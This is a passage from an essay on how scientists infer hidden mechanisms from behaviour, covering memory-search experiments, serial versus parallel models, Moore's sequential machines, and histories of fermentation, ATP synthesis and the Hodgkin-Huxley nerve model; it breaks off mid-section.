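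In *Human Problem Solving* (1972) they used the same method on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A solver might begin with the rightmost column, where D + D is 10, so T is 0 and she carries 1. The next column is L + L plus the carried 1, so R must be odd. In the leftmost column, 5 plus G makes R, so R must be more than 5, which leaves 7 or 9. In the column next to it, O plus E gives O again, so E must be either 0, or 9 with a 1 carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7. Continuing in this way, she will reach 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

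Everyone who solves the puzzle gets these numbers, though by different routes. Some people guess a digit for L, follow the consequences and back up when they reach a contradiction. Newell and Simon cut each transcript into short phrases, inferred from each phrase what the solver knew at that moment, and drew the attempt as a graph, including its dead ends and returns. Then they wrote a set of if-then rules, called a production system, for that solver. One rule might be that if the solver has just found the digit for a letter, they look for another column containing that letter. Newell and Simon then checked how much of the graph the rules could reproduce.

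This is a far stricter test than comparing solutions. Still, Newell and Simon wrote the rules to fit the transcripts, which accounts for some of the agreement. People also leave things out when they think aloud. A solver may say that T is 0 without being able to report how she remembered that 5 and 5 make 10.

The vision scientist David Marr had a more basic objection. As Cooper and Peebles (2015) report in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, Marr thought that Newell and Simon were aiming at mimicry instead of understanding, which could easily produce programs that "do no more than mimic in an unenlightening way". He wanted researchers to establish what a system computes and why before asking what procedure it uses. Otherwise they might mistake incidental features of a program for discoveries about the mind. For example, he complained that researchers had treated the lists in which the programming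 language LISP stores facts as theories of how people represent knowledge.

Marr was right that a program can match a transcript without explaining why its operations suit the problem. But knowing what a system computes is not enough to identify the procedure it uses. A theory of addition explains why 8 is the right answer to 2 + 6, but it fits both of the child's ways of counting. Cooper and Peebles also point out that a theory of what the mind computes makes no direct predictions about response times, which are among psychologists' main evidence about procedures.

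### Searching memory for a digit

Some mental steps are too quick to describe while doing them. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Saul Sternberg (1966) tried to discover one of these steps from response times alone. He showed eight students a series of between one and six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds after the last digit, the students got a warning signal and then saw a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it hadn't. They made mistakes on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so Sternberg could assume that they nearly always remembered the series, and that differences in response time came from how they used their memory of it.

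The average time rose in almost a straight line with the number of digits in memory. The best-fitting line started at 397 milliseconds and climbed by 37.9 milliseconds per digit, or about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits through many trials, and the slope was 38.3 milliseconds. Later experiments gave similar figures. Corbin and Marquer (2009), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, cite Sternberg's later range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item.

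Sternberg concluded that people do a serial search, comparing the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time and taking about 38 milliseconds for each comparison. The remaining 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the number of digits, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand.

He also concluded that people don't stop when they find a match. If they did, a "yes" to a series of *s* digits would take (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, because the match is equally likely to be anywhere in the series. For six digits that is 3.5 comparisons, while a "no" would still take all six. The line for "yes" answers would then be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. But the slopes were about equal, except that "yes" answers to a single digit were unusually fast in the first experiment. Sternberg called the search exhaustive because it apparently always continues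 to the end of the series.

Sternberg suggested how continuing to search after a match could save time, even though it looks wasteful. Perhaps checking whether a match has occurred is slow, and people can't compare digits while they do it. If each check takes 100 milliseconds and there are six digits, checking after every comparison would add up to 600 milliseconds, while checking once at the end would add only 100.

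Thinking aloud wouldn't have revealed any of this. Sternberg's students said they silently repeated the digits. But a search at 38 milliseconds per digit covers 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits in their heads. Sternberg concluded that the repetition was a separate activity that kept the digits in memory for the search.

He also considered whether people might make all the comparisons at once, in a parallel search. People took longer to answer when the series was longer, which rules out a search in which all the comparisons begin and end together. But a parallel search can still produce this result if the comparisons start together, each takes a varying time that doesn't depend on the others, and the person answers when the slowest one ends. The slowest of six comparisons will usually end later than the slowest of two.

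However, the times would rise by less with each added digit. If a single comparison takes 131 milliseconds on average and its time varies as described in the next part of this section, going from one digit to two adds 66 milliseconds, while going from five to six adds only 22. Sternberg calculated an upper limit on how fast the average could rise for any parallel search with independent comparison times. The students' times rose faster than that, which ruled out a large and natural class of parallel models, but not all of them.

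### A parallel search with the same times

Sternberg's argument assumes that a comparison runs as fast alongside others as it does alone. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, notes that the argument does not rule out the many parallel models with limited capacity, in which each comparison slows down as the number of comparisons increases. Several psychologists, including Townsend, had shown by the early 1970s that such models could produce Sternberg's straight line.

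In the simplest case, the time a comparison takes is exponentially distributed, which means the chance that it ends in the next millisecond doesn't depend on how long it has already run. If that chance is *v* per millisecond, the average time is 1/*v*. For Sternberg's 38 milliseconds, *v* is 1/38.

In the serial model, the person compares one item at a time at rate *v*, so a comparison ends every 38 milliseconds on average. In the parallel model, all *m* unfinished items run at once but share the same total capacity, so each runs at *v*/*m*. The total rate at which items finish is therefore *m* times *v*/*m*, which is *v*. When an item finishes, its share is split equally among the others, so the remaining *m* − 1 items each run at *v*/(*m* − 1) and the total rate is still *v*.

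With four digits in memory, the search goes as follows.

| Items unfinished | Serial: average time for the item under comparison | Parallel: average time each item would need at its current rate | Average wait until the next item finishes, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 ms | 152 ms | 38 ms |
| 3 | 38 ms | 114 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 38 ms | 76 ms | 38 ms |
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |

Either search takes 152 milliseconds on average, and the times vary from trial to trial by the same amount in both models. For example, the chance that a serial search has finished no items after 38 milliseconds is *e*⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. In the parallel search, each item runs at a quarter of the speed, so it has a 78 per cent chance of being unfinished by then. The chance that all four are unfinished is 0.78⁴, which is again about 37 per cent. The same holds at any other moment and after any number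 of finishes, so the entire distribution of total times is identical. Running more people through Sternberg's experiment, even a million, therefore couldn't separate these two models.

Yet the models describe different mechanisms. Twenty milliseconds into a typical serial search, one comparison is under way and the other three haven't begun, whereas in the parallel search all four are under way. Townsend stresses that a parallel machine made of "wires, gears or neurons" doesn't work like a serial one, even when one set of equations can imitate the other.

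Townsend found that many researchers still treated a rising line as proof of serial search. Some said that a serial model was simpler, but he replied that simplicity is hard to measure and that serial models aren't always simpler. Others might call a search serial purely by convention, but an unchallenged convention tends to become accepted as fact. A flat line would be better evidence against serial search than a rising line is for it, because a serial search could produce a flat line only by speeding up in exact proportion to the number of items. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still describes serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart".

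### Machines that nobody may open

The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that an experimenter can never identify some machines from their behaviour alone. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, he imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step the experimenter supplies an input, and the machine moves to a new state that depends only on its old state and the input. It also displays an output that depends on its state. The experimenter may choose any inputs and record all the outputs, but may not look inside. Moore compared the experimenter to a psychiatrist, who talks to the patient, rather than a brain surgeon.

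Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp lights on every third press. A machine with three states in a cycle would do this, and so would a machine with six states that goes through two copies of that cycle before returning to the start. No series of presses will distinguish them, because they always respond identically. Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, there is exactly one smallest machine with the same behaviour, apart from the names of the states. An experimenter can hope to find this smallest machine, but the box may contain a larger one.

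The experimenter may also fail to distinguish machines that do behave differently. If the lamp has lit on every third press for 300 presses, the box could still contain a counter that turns the lamp off for good after press 300. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of tests, some other machine would give the same results on all of those tests and a different result on a later one.

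The experimenter can escape this second difficulty if he knows beforehand how many states the machine has, that it can get from any state to any other, and that no two states are duplicates. A finite experiment will then identify the machine. This is little help with a brain, because the experiment that Moore's proof provides gets enormously longer as the number of states grows, and even ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible states. People also learn and get tired during an experiment, so the psychologist isn't testing the same machine from one hour to the next.

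Moore's experimenter sees outputs but not how long they take. A real experimenter can time them, which may distinguish machines that give the same outputs, but may also fail to do so, as the serial and parallel searches show.

### Pictures and descriptions

The psychologist John Anderson made a similar argument about mental images in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists were then arguing about what is in the mind when somebody imagines, say, a letter R lying on its side. One camp thought an image is like a picture, in which neighbouring points of the letter are also neighbours in the representation. The other thought it is propositional, consisting of statements such as "there is an upright stroke" and "a loop joins it at the top right". The best evidence for the picture view came from Roger Shepard's laboratory, where people took longer to recognise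 a shape the further it was turned, as if they were rotating a picture of it in their heads.

Anderson argued that a propositional theory could always be made to match a theory that uses mental pictures. Suppose *R* rotates a picture and *f* translates each picture into a description. The propositional theory can imitate *R* by translating the description back into a picture with *f*⁻¹, applying *R*, and translating the result into a description with *f*. After any number of operations, the description is still the translation of the picture in the other theory, so both theories lead to the same answers. A pictorial theory can imitate a propositional one in the same way.

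The argument requires that the two codes preserve the same distinctions, so that pictures and descriptions correspond one to one. It also requires a procedure for translating in each direction. For the theories to predict the same times, the imitating operation must take exactly as long as the one it imitates. Anderson concluded that without decisive physiological data, nobody could establish whether images are pictures or propositions. He allowed that researchers might still prefer one theory because it was simpler or more efficient.

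Two critics replied in 1979. Frederick Hayes-Roth questioned whether the construction produces a real competitor. A theory that translates descriptions into pictures, rotates the pictures and translates them back contains the whole of its rival, and the translations take extra time. A defender could answer that nobody knows how quickly the brain performs its basic operations, so the theory can assume faster ones, or a single operation that replaces all three steps. But then the defender has to choose those speeds purely to make the theory as fast as its rival.

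Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading opponent of mental pictures, didn't accept that the debate over them couldn't be settled. He argued that psychologists want a model that goes through the same steps as the person, not just one that gives the same answers, and that they have evidence about those steps, such as how the time a task takes grows as the task gets harder. He agreed that other theories could always fit the data, but thought this was true of every science and no special problem for psychology.

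The rotated letter shows how much can depend on extra assumptions. In a propositional theory, a statement might give the letter's tilt as 120 degrees. To match Shepard's results, the theory needs a rule that changes this number in small steps, perhaps 10 degrees every 20 milliseconds, so that turning the letter upright takes 240 milliseconds. Neither the idea of a description nor that of a picture requires such steps. A description could change 120 to 0 at once, and a picture could be erased and redrawn upright. People who favour pictures tend to assume that an image must pass through the angles in between because a solid object would. Newell, who admired Shepard's data, doubted that the rotation was really continuous, partly because the visual system appears to take samples rather than work continuously.

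Anderson proved that for every theory there is another that can match its predictions, but he did not prove that the two are equally believable. If the second theory needs a new assumption for each new experiment, while the first predicts the results from assumptions it already has, a researcher has good reason to prefer the first. Neither theory of images had this advantage as long as its supporters could choose the operations freely.

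### What narrows the field

Researchers can improve on Sternberg's first experiment by choosing a measurement for which the surviving models predict different results. Townsend describes several for serial and parallel search. In one, the experimenter deliberately slows some of the comparisons. Suppose there are two items, each comparison normally takes 40 milliseconds, and the experimenter can add 20 milliseconds to either. A serial search takes 80 milliseconds normally, 100 with one item slowed, and 120 with both slowed. In a parallel search with full capacity for each item, the times are 40, 60 and 60, because the two delays overlap.

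That difference rules out many parallel models, but not the capacity-sharing one. Its two items each run at half speed while both are being processed, so a normal search, with 40 milliseconds of work per item, takes 80 milliseconds. If one item is slowed and needs 60 milliseconds of work, the other still finishes after 80, and the slowed item completes its remaining 20 milliseconds of work at full speed, for a total of 100. With both slowed, the search takes 120. These times are the same as the serial model's. Townsend's method assumes that each delay affects only its own comparison, but here slowing one item also delays the other because they share capacity.

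In another test, every item on display is a target, and the person can answer as soon as she finds one. With more targets, most parallel searches should get faster, since any of the items may finish first. A serial search should take the same time, because the first item she checks is always a target. Townsend reports that the experiments mostly favour parallel processing. The exponential parallel model that shares its capacity evenly again makes the same prediction as a serial search, because its first finish always comes at rate *v*, whatever the number of targets. It therefore can't explain the experiments in which more targets made the search faster.

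Errors can help distinguish between methods that give the same correct answers. Every correct method for 52 − 38 gives 14, but a child who answers 26 may have taken the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. Experimenters can also cause errors by cutting a task short. If they interrupt a serial search, at most one item should be half processed, while a parallel search could leave several half processed. People searching in parallel should therefore more often confuse several items with similar ones in the same trial. Townsend cautions that a single process switching rapidly between items would also leave several half processed, so the test can't distinguish it from a truly parallel search. White (2026) has extended the standard models of the test with several targets so that they predict errors as well as response times, which provides more ways to show that a model is wrong.

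Changes with practice also provide evidence about the mechanism. In some search tasks, the number of items affects response time less and less with practice, until it has almost no effect. Townsend thinks the simplest explanation is that people searched in parallel all along and gained capacity, since otherwise they would have had to switch from one kind of mechanism to another. Simplicity is a reason to prefer his explanation, but it doesn't rule out a switch, and some psychologists have proposed detailed models in which the mechanism does change.

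Brain damage can also help distinguish models that make the same predictions about healthy people, if they predict different patterns of failure. But the artificial networks with double dissociations showed that a single mechanism can break down in more than one way, so psychologists can't infer the components from the symptoms alone.

Limits on memory and speed rule out models that would work only in a more capable system. Newell cites a thesis in which Donald Dansereau modelled how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. One way is to work out 10 × 638 = 6,380, remember it while working out 7 × 638 = 4,466, and add the two to get 10,846. It would be unrealistic to model people as never forgetting the 6,380. Dansereau's model had half a dozen or more adjustable quantities, including the times for moving numbers in and out of memory. He measured them in separate small experiments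 instead of choosing the values that best fit the multiplication times, so the model was much less likely to match those times by accident.

Models usually have more room than that. Cooper and Peebles describe a study by Cooper, Yule and Fox from 2003 in which people played doctor. They could ask whether a patient had a headache, a temperature or other symptoms, and they learned from feedback which symptoms tended to go with which disease. The researchers compared three kinds of model:

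- A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence. It assumed at first that each symptom was less likely than not in any disease, and preferred questions that might confirm its current diagnosis.
- An associationist model, which strengthens or weakens links between symptoms and diseases. Its links started out strongly negative, and a little random noise made recent cases count for more.
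- A hypothesis-testing model, which looks for symptoms that would confirm a guess. The contents of its working memory faded with time.

All three models reproduced the main features of people's behaviour. Cooper and Peebles conclude that when researchers are free to add assumptions about memory, bias and starting values, they can make models of one kind imitate models of another. More recent models fitted to people's choices have the same problem, as do the rival algorithms that researchers have proposed for small neural networks.

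Researchers still disagree about memory search, even with fewer models left to consider. Snodgrass and Townsend's *Comparing parallel and serial models* (1980) showed that average response times can separate serial from parallel models if the times differ both between matches and mismatches and between item positions. In two experiments with five people, a serial model that stops at the match fitted better than a parallel model with fixed capacity. The results ruled out the exhaustive serial search that Sternberg had inferred. But Sternberg reviewed fifty years of evidence in 2016 and still thought exhaustive serial search best explained his task, according to Emory University's teaching page *Scanning Short-Term Memory*.

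### Twenty questions

Newell thought psychologists were asking the wrong kind of question. At a symposium in the early 1970s, he listed 59 phenomena they had discovered, including Sternberg's straight line, and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, including serial or parallel and exhaustive or self-terminating. He said they behaved as if they were playing twenty questions with nature, where each answer halves the possibilities. But the questions remained unsettled. In one of his examples, people hear different digits in each ear and find it easier to report them ear by ear than pair by pair. Donald Broadbent had explained this in 1958 by the time it takes to switch attention between the ears. Some hundreds of papers later, *Science* had just published another explanation, based on how fast memories fade.

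Newell blamed this partly on people's ability to do the same task in different ways, depending on their goals, what they know and small details of the instructions. Averaging over those ways can create a pattern that fits nobody. If ten people each learn a rule suddenly, one on the first trial, one on the second, and so on, their average score climbs by ten percentage points a trial, although no one learned gradually. Newell took a real example from David Klahr's work on how quickly people can tell the number of dots in a small group. The time rose by 66 milliseconds per dot in the mixed data, but by only 25 in one person's trials without eye movements.

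Something similar may have happened with memory search. Researchers later used a more sensitive version of the test that slows individual comparisons. They found strong evidence of serial search in some cases and parallel search in others, varying with the person and the timing of the stimuli. If so, there is no single answer to whether people search memory serially, and the average of 38 milliseconds may combine more than one mechanism.

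Newell's remedies all make it harder to change one part of a theory without affecting the rest. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the task. They could study everything involved in one complicated activity, such as chess, so that all their experiments had to fit together. Or they could write a single program that can do many small tasks when given the instructions. Cooper and Peebles recommend something close to the last option, which they call a cognitive architecture. It is a theory of the mind's subsystems and how they interact, and researchers build their models of particular tasks within it. If somebody speeds up the architecture's memory to fit Sternberg's times, its predictions for mental arithmetic should change as well.

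That improves on fitting each experiment separately, but somebody still has to choose the architecture. Newell compared the problem to working out a computer's machine language from what its programs print, without seeing their code. He recognised that an immense number of designs could run almost any method. Because they differ in speed and in how much memory they need, he hoped, but did not prove, that a large and varied enough set of tasks would identify the right one.

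## Three biological cases in which both strategies were used

Unlike Moore's experimenter, biochemists and physiologists can often open the system they are studying, take it apart and sometimes put it back together. Even so, they worked for years with wrong models, which described merely possible mechanisms, before they found out how yeast turns sugar into alcohol, how cells make most of their ATP (adenosine triphosphate, the molecule they use to power their work), and how a nerve cell fires.

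### Yeast juice

In the late nineteenth century, most biologists thought only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 Eduard Buchner was grinding up yeast with quartz sand to make extracts for medical use. According to UC San Diego's *Mechanistic Ideas of Life*, a set of lecture slides, he added sugar to an extract as a preservative and noticed bubbles of gas. The extract contained no living cells, but it was turning sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide.

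Breaking open the cells was an analytic step. Buchner then localised the whole of fermentation in one enzyme, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, which he called zymase. Bechtel (1986) recounts in *Building Interlevel Theories* that this claim soon failed. Fermentation in the juice slowed sharply after a few minutes, and Arthur Harden and William Young found that zymase couldn't work without a second, smaller substance that survived heating. The juice also needed phosphate.

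Harden (1914), in *Alcoholic Fermentation*, describes an experiment in which yeast juice with glucose gave off a steady 1.4 cubic centimetres of gas every five minutes. In an equal portion with added phosphate, the rate rose to about 9.5 and was back at 1.4 after an hour. The phosphate had produced 38 cubic centimetres of extra carbon dioxide, close to the 38.9 expected if each phosphate yielded one molecule of gas. A second dose of phosphate produced another 39.

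Another chemist, Wroblewski, had already noticed that phosphate speeds up fermentation, but he thought it was acting as a buffer, which keeps the acidity steady. Korman (1974), in *The discovery of fructose-1,6-diphosphate*, explains that Harden and Young went further because they asked what became of the phosphate. They found it attached to sugar, in a compound they called hexosediphosphate, and worked out this equation:

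2 C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 phosphate → 2 CO₂ + 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 H₂O + hexosediphosphate

For every sugar molecule that becomes alcohol and carbon dioxide, another picks up two phosphates.

### Why they rejected the right compound

Hexosediphosphate is an intermediate in the fermentation of sugar to alcohol, but Harden and Young decided that it was a by-product. Biochemists of the time had a rule that an intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar, because sugar has to turn into the intermediate before it can turn into alcohol. Hexosediphosphate fermented very slowly in the juice, and living yeast didn't ferment it at all.

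Harden made another argument against two chemists who thought that all the alcohol came from a sugar phosphate. If they were right, fermentation should have been fastest when hexosediphosphate was most plentiful. But it slowed down as soon as the free phosphate ran out, which was when there was the most hexosediphosphate.

Both arguments would be sound if fermentation were a simple chain in which each compound turns into the next without any other reactant. But a later step in the real pathway also takes up free phosphate, so fermentation slows when phosphate runs out, even if plenty of hexosediphosphate remains. Preparing the juice was the analytic step that made the experiments possible, but Bechtel adds that it also damaged the mechanism by destroying some crucial enzymes.

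Harden and Young's equation was nevertheless correct for their yeast juice, and the modern pathway explains why. Yeast uses two ATPs on each glucose molecule and makes four. A living cell uses the two extra ATPs for other work. If the juice can no longer do that work, they are used to attach two phosphates to another sugar molecule. Half the sugar then ferments, and the other half accumulates as hexosediphosphate. Harden and Young measured the amounts accurately, but those amounts fitted both the mechanism they proposed and the actual one.

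### Neuberg's pathway

After excluding the phosphate compounds, researchers looked for simpler intermediates. They took their candidates from ordinary chemistry, where alkalis can break sugar down through three-carbon compounds such as methylglyoxal. A real intermediate should both ferment fast enough and be present in fermenting cells, and pyruvic acid met both conditions.

In 1913 Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb combined these compounds into a complete pathway:

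1. Glucose splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal and two of water.
2. To start the process off, two molecules of methylglyoxal react with water, and one becomes pyruvic acid while the other becomes glycerol.
3. Pyruvic acid breaks down into carbon dioxide and acetaldehyde.
4. Acetaldehyde and another methylglyoxal react with water. The acetaldehyde becomes alcohol, and the methylglyoxal becomes pyruvic acid, which goes back to step 3.

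This is an example of the synthetic strategy. The atoms balance at every step, each step resembles a known kind of reaction, and the sequence ends in the right products. The pathway was wrong, although biochemists thought highly of it for about twenty years.

There was evidence against Neuberg's pathway from the beginning. Harden lists several attempts to ferment methylglyoxal with yeast or yeast juice, all of which failed. Supporters replied that a substance added from outside may behave differently from the same substance made inside the cell. This was reasonable, and Harden noted that one of the tests used enough methylglyoxal to interfere with the juice. But the same argument could have been made for hexosediphosphate, which biochemists had ruled out for failing the same test. Neuberg's pathway also gave no role to phosphate, although the juice needed it.

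The evidence for the second half of the pathway was much better. Yeast has an enzyme, carboxylase, that breaks down pyruvic acid as fast as yeast ferments an equivalent amount of sugar. The encyclopedia entry *Neuberg, Carl Alexander* lists carboxylase among Neuberg's discoveries. When Neuberg and Kerb gave a kilogram of pyruvic acid to 22 kilograms of yeast, the yeast produced 241 grams more alcohol than it did alone, or 360 grams more when they also added glycerol. A kilogram of pyruvic acid can yield at most 523 grams of alcohol.

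Cells have enzymes that process methylglyoxal. Neuberg, one of their discoverers, mistakenly thought they carried out the main pathway for breaking down sugar. The *Glyoxalase Centennial conference introduction* describes their function as defence against methylglyoxal, which damages other molecules in the cell.

### Phosphate returns

Gustav Embden studied the problem in muscle, which turns sugar into lactic acid by nearly the same reactions that yeast uses to make alcohol. In 1912 he found that juice pressed from muscle produced lactic acid, but that adding glucose did not increase the amount. He guessed that the acid came from another compound already in the juice. Because the juice produced equal numbers of lactic acid and phosphoric acid molecules, he thought this compound might contain both. When he added Harden and Young's hexosediphosphate, the juice made more lactic acid.

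In 1925 Otto Meyerhof extracted from muscle all the enzymes that make lactic acid, which a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024) calls the turning point in working out the pathway. Researchers could now poison the extract with fluoride and use what accumulated to locate the blocked step. Meyerhof found that hexosediphosphate built up. In 1930 Fritz Lipmann and Karl Lohmann found a phosphate compound that was unusually hard to break down, and another researcher identified 3-phosphoglyceric acid in fermenting yeast but took it for a side product.

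To explain these results, Embden proposed in 1933 that hexosediphosphate splits into two three-carbon sugars, each carrying a phosphate. One becomes 3-phosphoglyceric acid, which loses its phosphate to become pyruvic acid, and pyruvic acid then becomes lactic acid. Lipmann and Lohmann's resistant compound was a mixture of two of the three-carbon products. People who believed in Neuberg's pathway had already had access to nearly all the evidence.

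Embden's proposal was also partly guesswork. His experiments hadn't detected one of the compounds it required, and he had been lucky with his original clue, that working muscle releases phosphate. Bechtel notes that most of this phosphate comes from ATP and phosphocreatine, another energy store, not from the compound Embden was looking for.

Other researchers worked out what the phosphate was for. Physiologists had assumed that muscles get their energy directly from making lactic acid, but Einar Lundsgaard found that frog muscles poisoned with iodoacetate still contracted without making lactic acid. They broke down phosphocreatine instead. Meyerhof and Lohmann then proposed that phosphate groups carry energy from the breakdown of sugar to the muscle by way of ATP.

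In 1937 Dorothy Needham noticed that muscle made more phosphocreatine per molecule of lactic acid than the known steps could supply. She predicted that the step in which the three-carbon sugar loses hydrogen must also make ATP. She and a colleague confirmed this the same year. In 1939 Negelein and Brömel found the compound responsible, in which the sugar has picked up a second phosphate that it then passes to ADP to make ATP.

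Bechtel concludes that both strategies were necessary, because researchers who took cells apart supplied the compounds and Embden and Meyerhof supplied the arrangement. That is right, though Neuberg had also supplied an arrangement. Embden's was better because its intermediates included compounds that other people had isolated from working extracts, and because later researchers could use it to predict the amount of each product. The rule about rates did more harm than good while the extracts were incomplete and researchers applied it selectively, even though it seemed to be the strictest test available.

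### The intermediate nobody could isolate

Fermentation supplies only a small part of the ATP in most animal cells. Mitochondria make most of the rest. Their inner membrane contains a chain of molecules that pass electrons from food to oxygen, and the cell uses the energy this releases to attach phosphate to ADP, making ATP. By the 1950s biochemists knew a good deal about the electron transfer and about the formation of ATP, but not how the first powered the second.

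Negelein and Brömel's compound led the biochemist Bill Slater to propose in 1953 that the electron chain also makes a high-energy compound, which then transfers its energy to ATP. This was a sensible guess, since cells were already known to make ATP that way. Over the next two decades several laboratories looked for the compound and some reported finding it, but none of the candidates held up. This didn't refute the idea, because the compound might have been too scarce or too short-lived to isolate, and its supporters could keep explaining each failure away.

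Peter Mitchell suggested in 1961 that there was no such compound. In his model, the electron chain pumps protons (hydrogen ions) across the membrane. The protons can't easily leak back, so they build up on one side. They return through the enzyme that makes ATP, and their flow drives the enzyme.

This was the synthetic strategy again, and at first Mitchell had little direct evidence. But his model explained some odd facts. Mitochondria normally make ATP from electron transport only if their membranes form closed compartments, and there was no obvious reason why a chemical intermediate would require this. Certain poisons, such as dinitrophenol, let the electron chain run while stopping ATP production, although they have little in common chemically. In Mitchell's model, they only need to share the ability to carry protons through the membrane, which removes the proton gradient that drives ATP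 production.

### The acid bath

André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe tested the proposed link directly in 1966. They used chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, because chloroplasts also make ATP with an electron chain and a membrane. They soaked broken spinach chloroplasts in acid at pH 4 until the inside of the membrane compartments was acidic too. Then they quickly moved them to a solution at pH 8 containing ADP and phosphate. Each step on the pH scale is a factor of ten, so free protons were about 10,000 times as concentrated inside as outside. The chloroplasts made ATP in the dark, when light could not be driving the electron chain.

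Jagendorf and Uribe intervened on the proposed cause itself by creating a proton gradient without the electron chain, and this produced ATP. Poisoning the chain stops ATP production, but that would happen with either mechanism, since both a chemical intermediate and a proton gradient depend on the chain.

The acid bath showed that a proton gradient could drive ATP production, but the chloroplast membranes still contained everything else that might be involved. A defender of the chemical intermediate could still argue that perhaps the gradient was a side store of energy, and the protons flowing back had made the intermediate, which had then made the ATP.

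### Building the process from parts

Answering this reply required leaving the other parts out. Efraim Racker had spent years taking the mitochondrial membrane apart. When his laboratory stripped off one protein, the membrane still passed electrons to oxygen but stopped making ATP, and when they put the protein back, it made ATP again. Bechtel and Abrahamsen recount that Humberto Fernández-Morán had seen small knobs on the inner membrane with an electron microscope, and the protein turned out to be their main part. Fernández-Morán had found the part by its shape and Racker's laboratory had found it by what it did, so each discovery made the other more credible.

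In 1974 Racker and Walther Stoeckenius built a system that had never existed in nature. They made tiny bubbles, or vesicles, out of fatty molecules from soybeans. They gave the vesicles' membranes the ATP-making enzyme from cow heart mitochondria and a purple protein from a microbe that lives in very salty water. The purple protein pumps protons when light falls on it. The vesicles made ATP when the researchers shone a light on them.

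Biologists call this kind of experiment reconstitution. This one was persuasive because the two proteins came from such different organisms. The purple protein does not pass electrons along a chain, so it is hard to see how it could have produced the particular compound that mitochondria were thought to use. The obvious link between the two proteins was the protons that the purple protein pumped.

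Reconstitution tests whether a set of parts is enough to produce a phenomenon, which removing parts one at a time cannot do. It also exposes forgotten parts, because the rebuilt system won't work without them. Researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks by setting a circuit's weights by hand. But in a biological reconstitution, the ingredients may be impure, so that an unlisted part contributes to the result. A rebuilt system that works may also be only a possible mechanism. For example, a vesicle with a light-driven pump can make ATP, but a cow's heart doesn't make ATP that way.

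Mitchell's model therefore needed evidence from ordinary mitochondria as well. He and Jennifer Moyle had measured protons leaving mitochondria when the electron chain started up, and the poisons stopped ATP production by draining the gradient. Together with the acid bath and vesicle experiments, these results showed that the gradient forms when the electron chain runs, that ATP production fails without it, and that it is enough to drive the enzyme. Mitchell won the Nobel Prize in 1978.

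However, Mitchell wrongly thought that the protons took a direct part in the reaction by which the enzyme makes ATP. Paul Boyer argued instead that the flow of protons turns part of the enzyme, and that this rotation changes the enzyme's shape so that it releases finished ATP. In 1997 researchers in Japan attached a glowing filament to the enzyme's core and watched it rotate under a microscope as the enzyme ran in reverse, breaking ATP down. The experiments that had established the gradient couldn't have decided between the two ideas, because both predict that protons go in and ATP comes out.

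### The nerve impulse in an equation

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who modeled the action potential, were unusually clear about the limits of their model. The action potential is the brief electrical pulse by which a nerve cell sends a signal. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a pulse, this voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and then falls below its resting level, and for a short time the cell is harder to excite. Ions, or charged atoms, cause these changes by crossing the cell's membrane. Sodium flows in during the rise, and potassium flows out during the fall.

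Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the squid, which has nerve fibres thick enough to put electrodes inside. They used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage while they measured the current through it. In 1952 they published an equation for the total current, *I*:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *G*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. The second is the potassium current. *G*ₖ is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, a measure of how easily potassium can cross it. *V*ₖ is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow, so the current grows as *V* moves away from it. The third term is the corresponding current for sodium, and the last is a small leak of other ions.

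The letters *n*, *m* and *h* stand for numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time. Potassium conductance is proportional to *n*⁴, so it is only about 6 per cent of its maximum when *n* is 0.5, but 66 per cent when *n* reaches 0.9. The fourth power therefore delays the potassium current. Sodium conductance is proportional to *m*³*h*. When the voltage goes up, *m* rises quickly and *h* falls more slowly. If *m* is 0.9 and *h* is still 0.5, the conductance is 0.9³ × 0.5, or 36 per cent of its maximum. A moment later *m* may be 0.95 and *h* only 0.1, which gives 9 per cent. The sodium current therefore rises quickly and then shuts off while the potassium current is only beginning to rise.

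Hodgkin and Huxley could use this equation to calculate the shape and size of the pulse, the threshold for triggering it, its speed along the fibre, and the recovery period afterwards. They had fitted the equation to currents at fixed voltages, so correctly predicting the moving pulse was a real success.

### What they refused to conclude

The equation can be read as a description of parts, and Hodgkin and Huxley had a picture of this kind in mind. In such a picture, sodium can cross at some spot in the membrane only if three "activation" particles have moved into place and one "inactivation" particle is not blocking the way. If each activation particle is in place with probability *m*, independently of the others, and the way is unblocked with probability *h*, then sodium can cross with probability *m* × *m* × *m* × *h*, or *m*³*h*.

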